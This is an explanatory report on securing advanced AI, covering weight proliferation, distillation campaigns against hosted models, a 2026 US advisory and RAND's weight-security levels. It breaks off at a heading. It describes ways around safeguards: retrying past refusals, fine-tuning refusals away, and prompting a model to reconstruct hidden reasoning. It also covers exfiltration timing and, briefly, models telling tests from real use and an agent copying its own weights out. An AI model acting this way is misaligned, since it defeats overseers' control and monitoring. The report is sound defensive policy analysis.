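# Security problems in governing advanced AI: proliferation, attribution and fail-safes

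## What does a governance regime have to secure, and against whom?

AI governance covers the laws, international agreements, institutions and company policies that people use to decide how to develop and use artificial intelligence, and to enforce those decisions. Some of this work concerns fairness, jobs or privacy, and some concerns security. A government can require a company to test a powerful model before releasing it, and two governments can agree to limit the models they train. Neither rule achieves much if an outsider can copy the model, retrain it for a purpose its makers ruled out, and attack somebody with it without leaving a trace.

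In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) name four things on which governance can act: the data that goes into a model, the computing hardware, the models and algorithms themselves, and their use in the world. They use "security" to mean protecting these from unauthorised access, use or tampering. They also warn that the aims of governance can conflict. For instance, giving many outsiders access to examine a system may make it harder to secure.

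### What a powerful model consists of

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, explains that a training algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its performance where it makes mistakes. The model's abilities come from this process, not from hand-written instructions, and are stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai introduced in August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill about three quarters of a terabyte, which fits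 on an ordinary portable disk.

Developers build a model in stages. The first, pre-training, takes the most computing power and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does well in a particular field. Anyone who holds the weights can continue training the model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning alone, and the new model was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back the weights for safety tests.

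Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, costs little by comparison. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* for one of its tests, a simulated attack on a company network in which a model may work through up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words. A run cost about $85 with a leading American model from the previous winter and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

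Distillation avoids some of the expense of training a model by teaching it to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only the stronger model's outputs, not its weights. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, excluding the cost of pre-training. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on text generated by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost them under $600, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

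Building a powerful model takes chips, training data and know-how and produces weights, and some of these are much easier to guard than others. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, takes up an earlier argument that regulators can detect chips, count them and deny people access to them. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they have little exclusive control over it. Know-how is even harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on.

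The weights, by contrast, are one large digital object, which few people need to read in full. The American research organisation RAND (2024) argued for concentrating on protecting the weights because they condense everything else that went into the model. An imitator without them has to find the data, methods and computing power all over again, while a thief who has them needs only chips for inference and the architecture (the plan of how the network fits together), which the weights themselves may reveal.

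### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an account or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and alter. People often call such models open source, though most of their developers keep the training code and data to themselves. Some open-weight models need specialised machines, but Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that others run on a personal device. Some arrangements fall in between, such as hosted models that customers may fine-tune through the provider's interface. For security, the distinction that matters is whether the weights stay under the provider's control.

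When a model is hosted, every request passes through the provider's machines. The provider can keep logs, look for signs of misuse, ask customers who they are and ban some of them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that it can update its safety filters, revoke access or shut the system down entirely. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which users download more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, because Hugging Face can delete its own copy of a model but not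 the copies on other people's disks.

Users can also get around the safeguards of an open-weight model. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, which a user can leave out. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning removes them, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals without fine-tuning, by trying again a few times.

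The features of open-weight models that worry regulators are often the ones users want. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that no data goes back to the model's maker, that users can adapt the model to their own tasks, and that they can depend on it because no provider can change or withdraw it. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case, emphasising competition and Americans' control over the technology they rely on. Casper and colleagues write mainly about the risks, but they count independent research and the decentralisation of power among the benefits. A firm that builds its products on an open-weight model values the assurance that nobody can switch the model off, but this also means that a regulator can't switch it off in an emergency.

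How much the choice between the two forms of release matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, and that gap has shrunk. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking skills of hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities level with those of an OpenAI model six months older. The two government bodies used their own sets of tests and got similar results, which makes their estimates somewhat more credible. The estimates describe past lags, though, and AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two hosted models made in April 2026.

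### The actors

A regime also has to guard against careless developers, who mean no harm but can lose control of a model through weak protection or a hasty release. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites in breach of the terms. Security practice still varies. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

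Criminals have less need for the most capable models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, attributes the risk from the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes expertise and infrastructure.

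Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. They may act out of grievance or because someone has bribed or blackmailed them, and an attacker may also get an accomplice hired. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that the insider threat was serious.

Rival states may steal model weights, and they may also break agreements they have joined. RAND sorts attacks into five grades by the resources behind them and defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection needed against one grade. Of the 38 methods of stealing weights that it examined, eight were probably beyond everyone except attackers in the two highest grades, which include the operations of capable states. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million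 to $800 million on its cyber operations. Its experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, which is unsurprising given how few of the strongest attackers' operations become public.

AI agents are the newest entry on the list. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, often for hours and with little supervision, and it may do things its operator did not intend. In July 2026 Hugging Face had to defend itself against what *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes as an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. Like an insider, an agent starts with whatever passwords and permissions its operator has given it. Testing it beforehand offers limited reassurance because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

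No single standard of protection fits all of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that guarding know-how against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Such measures would be excessive for an organisation whose most likely thief is a petty criminal. Zhang complains that developers are often vague about the adversary they assume when they test a model for dangerous abilities, and proposes that they specify six attributes in advance: technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because a test may show that a model gives a beginner little help with a weapon without showing how much it would help a trained team with a year to spare.

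### Five connected problems

Proliferation is the spread of a powerful model, or of the ability to make one, to actors who did not have it. It can happen through deliberate release, leaks, theft, distillation or independent development. The other four problems are harmful fine-tuning, attribution, judging accusations, and fail-safes. Each becomes harder to solve once copies of the weights are circulating.

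A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's training data and refuse the job. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model unobserved and then share the altered version. Harmful fine-tuning therefore also adds to proliferation, because many others can use the result without repeating the work.

Attribution means establishing which model, account, person, organisation or state was responsible for an act. If an attacker used a hosted model, the provider's logs may show which account sent the instructions and when. If the attacker ran a copy of the weights, the provider has no logs of that use, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that users can remove the markers that developers use to label AI-made content. Investigators then have to rely on whatever other traces the attacker left. Identifying the model may not help them much, since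 anyone can download GLM-5.2. An attacker could also choose a rival country's model as a false flag, to make the attack look like someone else's work.

An accusation is an attribution that other people have to decide whether to believe. In June 2026, for example, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Its developer, Z.ai, did not answer a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The suggestion alone doesn't settle the question, and the companies concerned would hold the records that might. The stakes are higher between states, because an agreement to limit models deters cheating only if an accuser can convince others that a charge is true.

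Finally, a governance regime has to secure the means of stopping a system. A kill switch works when someone decides to use it, while a fail-safe puts the system into a safe state automatically when something goes wrong or permission lapses. The provider of a hosted model can cut off one account or all of them, but only if it knows which system is doing the damage, so shutdown here depends on attribution. The provider cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machines, and the same would be true if an agent managed to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

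Some control is still possible after the weights are lost. A copy has to run on chips, and the largest models need expensive machines, often in a data centre whose owner can keep records and cut off a customer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Delay also has some value. AISI describes the months between a hosted model and an open-weight equivalent as time in which defenders can prepare.

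People often compare these problems with two older cases, nuclear weapons and cyber conflict. Governments have held back the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, largely by controlling a scarce material, and chips look like something they could control in a similar way for AI. Cyber conflict is a closer comparison in other respects, because stealing weights is usually a hacking operation and victims of hacking have long struggled to show who was behind it. Kembery quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that the plans for the atomic bomb would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two, and concludes that control of a technology depends on technical facts that can change. For AI, the most important of these facts is the cost of copying. Fissile material is hard to make, and if a thief takes a kilogram, an inspector can notice that it is missing. Weights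 are also expensive to make, but copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

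## By what routes do powerful models spread?

A powerful model can spread when someone obtains a copy of its weights, uses it through somebody else's account, or trains another model on its answers. Knowledge of how to build such models also spreads, and the cost of building them falls. How much else the recipient needs depends heavily on the route. Someone who has copied the weights needs only chips to run them, while someone who has learned a training method also needs data, engineers and months of computing time.

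### Open release and theft

An open release gives recipients the weights permanently, but usually not what they would need to reproduce them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Developers can choose to publish more, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Without the data and code, people who download a model can adapt it, but they have to wait for the developer's next version or train their own.

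A thief gets the same kind of file, possibly of a model that its developer never intended to release. But the thief doesn't get the training data or the team, so the stolen model falls behind as the developer builds better ones.

### Resale of access

Some people use a hosted model through an intermediary because the model's provider won't deal with them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services that resell access anyway. They run large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread customers' requests across Anthropic's own interface and outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

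The customer can use a leading model, often the newest one, without specialised chips. It doesn't get a copy of the model, so it loses access if the provider finds and closes the accounts.

A reseller that passes on requests and answers can keep a record of both. These records are useful to anyone training a model, who can buy them without ever contacting the model's provider. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as a route that is hard to close.

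### How distillation works

A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. To distil a stronger hosted model (the teacher) into another model (the student), a developer sends the teacher many prompts, stores its answers and trains the student on them. For each token in a stored answer, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce that token after the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

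The algorithm minimises the sum of −log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) over all the stored answers, where p is the student's probability. A teacher's token adds about 2.3 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.5 if the probability is 0.6. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also copy the probabilities of the tokens the teacher did not choose, which carry extra information, but customers of a hosted model usually see only the text.

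Distillation works without the teacher model's weights because many different sets of weights can produce similar behaviour. The student model needs examples of what the teacher does, which show it how to apply the broad knowledge of language and facts it normally has from its own pre-training. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because they show the steps between a question and its solution.

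Distillation can also save a developer the work of having people judge answers. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* notes that a developer who avoids distillation has to pay for preference tuning, in which human annotators' judgements of answers guide the training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's staff had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Those grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well.

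Training one model on another's outputs can take little data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a story AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, estimates that some capabilities can be imitated with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars.

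As Reuters reported, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. It works best when aimed at something specific. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) observes that an imitator can spend all its queries on one valuable skill. A student may therefore come close to its teacher in programming but remain well behind in other areas. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

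*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research showing that distilled models often lose the safety training of their teachers. This is unsurprising when the imitator collects only useful answers to programming problems, because the student then sees few refusals. The student's developer can add safeguards, but the teacher's provider has no say in whether it does.

### How providers try to spot and limit distillation

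A single request made for distillation looks like any other request. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might also write. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send requests with coordinated timing.

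Usage limits on individual accounts do little against a large network of accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of obtaining more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts the number of fraudulent accounts at nearly 25,000. The average was therefore about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. To detect such a network, the provider has to find connections between accounts, which resellers obscure by mixing in requests from unrelated customers.

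Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. They can hide the model's reasoning and show only the result, though according to Anthropic, DeepSeek's staff got around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Providers can instead change the reasoning text slightly so that it still makes sense to a reader but misleads a model trained on it. In the experiments in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, models trained on altered text learned less than those trained on the original.

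*DistillGuard*, however, concluded that defences applied to a model's answers are generally insufficient. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) helps to explain why results differ. It varied the number of queries and distinct prompts available to the attacker, and also tested an attacker who can write the opening words of the model's answer. A defence could look effective against one attacker and weak against another, so developers who test a defence only against a simple attacker will probably overestimate it.

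Watermarks put a faint statistical pattern into a model's answers, which the provider may later be able to detect in a student model trained on those answers. This can support a lawsuit or an accusation, but only after the training has happened. Providers can sometimes detect copying earlier. Anthropic said it noticed a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

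### The September 2026 advisory

American accusations of distillation go back at least to 2024. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface that year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the complaint in a memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

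On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory, the most detailed official version of the allegations so far. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that awareness does not mean the government directed it.

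Much of the advisory describes how the companies disguised their use of American models. They reportedly went through "transfer stations", the grey market of resellers and proxies that hides where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one path, software automatically switched to another, and the companies checked the quality of the answers in case a provider had tampered with them.

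The agencies recommended that American companies watch for abnormal use, share information with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected to altering answers, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse ones without knowing it. That could harm someone relying on the model for medical or engineering work, so the value of the recommendation depends on how well providers can tell distillers from legitimate customers.

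The published entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models involved, the skills extracted and the approximate dates, but no account records or sample requests that an outsider could check. Some details don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. R1 had come out at the start of the year. DeepSeek updated both of its models later, but that does not explain the stated dates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

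These faults don't show that the campaigns never took place. Anthropic had already explained that it identified three of the companies by comparing internet addresses and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For DeepSeek, it said it had traced accounts to specific researchers. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

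China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the ministry's reply and added that the agencies had provided no evidence. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

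The two governments agree that distillation is common, so part of this dispute is about rules. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American AI companies are themselves being sued for training on other people's copyrighted work. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

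### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

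The volume of distilled data doesn't show how much it helped these models. Developers use trillions of tokens in pre-training, so billions of tokens of distilled answers cannot have made up most of the training data. They could still have had a large effect on later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples may help. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company whose success had alarmed American investors most. DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers or needed less.

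The University of Virginia's analysis suggests distilling different teachers into newly pre-trained models to see which abilities the models acquire. Training the same Chinese model with and without the American answers would be a more direct test, but only its developer has the data to do that. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports the claim that distillation helped Chinese companies acquire particular skills quickly, but not the claim that it mattered more than anything else they did.

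### Research insights

An imitator that learns how its rival trained a model can keep using the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or design knowledge that materially improves an AI system. Some insights concern training. One example is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Others improve a model after pre-training or make it cheaper to run.

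A RAND study, based on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews involving 20 specialists, identified 44 ways insights can leak. Many involve people rather than computers. An employee may say too much at a party, reveal a detail in a conference talk or take knowledge of a method to a new job. The specialists thought that even weak attackers could exploit such openings.

Insights into how to build models are harder to contain than weights. Weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, and copying that file takes time and produces unusual network traffic. Many engineers have to know an insight to do their jobs, and even if the code that contains it is protected, it can still leak through written plans or the inventors' memories. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a finished product. For example, competitors knew what to try once OpenAI had shown that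 a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length before replying.

The most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The transformer is simple enough that, according to the RAND workshop's participants, someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. But Google's researchers published it in 2017, as researchers often do with important methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should keep secret. For those a company does want to protect, they recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing up projects so that few people know the whole. This slows research because people have more trouble improving work they cannot discuss.

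Whoever receives a stolen insight needs chips, data and skilled staff to turn it into a working model, but can also sell it to somebody who has them. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences between answers. A company that had obtained this method before its publication could have improved every model it trained from then on. A thief who took the weights of a single model would have gained more at first but probably less over several years.

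### Independent rebuilding

A developer can also build an equivalent model without taking anything from the first one. It then has the weights, data and experience needed to make a successor, which is more than anyone gets by the other routes. However, it has the model later and still has to pay for chips and staff.

Better algorithms reduce the price of rebuilding an existing model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a training run that first took $100 million of computing would take about $35 million after one year and $12.5 million after two, even if chips became no cheaper. Meanwhile, the leading developers increase the computing power used to train their best models about fivefold each year. More organisations can therefore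 afford to rebuild an old frontier model, even as catching up with the current frontier becomes more expensive.

Published training costs can make rebuilding look cheaper than it is. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the computing for the final training run. The company said the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The three American agencies add that the figure omits what DeepSeek's distilled data would have cost to produce. Another team might need less experimentation now that DeepSeek has described its methods, but it couldn't count on reproducing V3 for $5.6 million.

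### How fast models spread

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers have not released the weights, by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. By this method, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

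Open-weight models can lag further behind closed models in the ability a regulator cares about than they do on average across many abilities. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on hacking and related skills and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on them.

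Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models on one fixed set of tests, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once the leading models answer nearly everything on an older test correctly, a weaker model can appear to catch up only because the leaders' scores can barely rise.

All these measures also compare only models that developers have released. If a company keeps a stronger model for its own use, the true lag is longer than the published one. And a lag in months doesn't show whether the trailing model is already good enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, though weaker than the best closed model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacks cost roughly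 $1,000 each.

Low prices also spread abilities by letting more people afford similar performance. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a combined index of tests and cost 60% as much.

That comparison covers the price customers pay to use a finished model. It leaves out the cost of training the model and how many companies could have trained it. It is also little help in estimating the full cost of a long task, where an agent may need many attempts and a person has to check the result.

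## Can model weights be protected from theft by a state?

A developer that doesn't publish its weights still has to stop others from copying them. States are the hardest attackers to keep out because they can spend years on one target, tamper with equipment before the buyer receives it, and recruit or threaten a company's staff. The security levels that RAND published in 2024 are the usual measure of how well a developer could resist them.

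### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking, such as guessing a password or exploiting an old flaw in outdated software. Others involve picking up signals that leak from electronic equipment, getting an accomplice hired, or breaking in with weapons. The list also includes distillation.

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out.

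The specialists RAND consulted scored how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company, but attackers can try more than once. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

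Each class has its own security level, which keeps the defences of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, encryption with managed keys, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
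| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central control of all copies, interfaces that make copying hard, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing where available, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

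Levels 4 and 5 both concern attacks by states, but they assume different amounts of effort. Level 4 covers operations that a leading agency could carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the few it treats as most important. A company could therefore stop routine espionage and still lose its weights to a government that made stealing them a top priority. RAND is cautious even about level 5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

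A developer can't make up for a gap in one kind of protection by spending more on another, since even excellent software is little help if a guard takes bribes. RAND therefore recommends that organisations complete one security level before investing heavily in the next, unless they have to move up several levels within a few years.

In 2024, RAND concluded that security level 5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for companies that sell access to their models over the internet.

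### How the main defences work

Storing the weights centrally, on a few monitored machines, reduces the number of places a thief can attack. Researchers and engineers tend to copy a model for experiments, and one forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server defeats the protection around all the others. Central storage also makes most other defences possible, because a company can't log access to copies it doesn't know about.

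The number of people with access matters for similar reasons. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting researchers test a model without being able to read its weights. A researcher sends instructions to a guarded server and gets the results back. This also limits what an outsider can do with a stolen employee password.

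Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but ordinary chips must decrypt them before calculating with them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's other software and its administrators can't read. Before the owner sends the key, the chip provides a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and runs approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for full-scale use.

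Confidential computing still has gaps. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the machine's main processor for part of their protection, and that chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to combine approved operations to leak information that none of them would leak alone.

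Companies can vet job candidates and employees for signs that they might steal or be vulnerable to pressure. They can check references, conduct interviews and monitor the use of sensitive systems, but they lack the records and legal powers behind a government security clearance. They can partly compensate by requiring two people to approve any operation on the weights, so that a thief has to corrupt both.

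Supply chain controls guard against equipment that arrives already compromised. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every protection that depends on it. Buyers can inspect samples with X-rays and electrical tests, keep lists of approved manufacturers, and connect devices from different suppliers in series so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. RAND extends this scrutiny to a data centre's air conditioners.

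### How long it takes to copy the weights out

A limit on outgoing data works even if an attacker has beaten the other digital defences, because hardware at the boundary caps the number of bits sent out per second and a stolen password can't raise that cap.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number, occupies 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the times for slower connections, and for a thief who first compresses the weights to 4 bits each.

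| Outgoing limit | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

Compression to 4 bits is realistic because engineers often round weights this way to make models cheaper to run, usually with little loss of quality. A thief who already has an earlier version of the model might reduce the amount of data further by copying only the differences. If a company keeps the same weights at four sites, a thief with access to all four can copy a quarter from each, which cuts the time by another factor of four.

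The limit must also be high enough for the model to serve its users. A token is about four characters of English, or 32 bits as plain text, so 100 kilobits per second can carry roughly 3,000 tokens a second, enough for about 60 people receiving answers at 50 tokens a second each. A service for 10,000 simultaneous users would need 16 megabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the uncompressed weights in under six days.

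A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out the model's answers and reveal the theft. A thief who disguised the weights as ordinary answers and used only 1% of the traffic would need about 19 months, or half that with 4-bit compression. Some thieves can wait that long. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A developer therefore needs to monitor outgoing traffic as well as limit it.

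RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that much depends on the use they had in mind. A tight limit is feasible for a model that a few dozen researchers use internally, but not for a popular public service.

A slow enough theft is also worth much less to the thief, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by roughly four to seven months. If the developer limited outgoing data to about 250 kilobits per second, copying the 4-bit version would take six months, and by then the thief might be able to download a similar model for free. This reasoning is weaker for a model that the developer has kept for internal use, which may be much further ahead of any public model.

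Data limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so they have to be combined with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

### The SL5 standard

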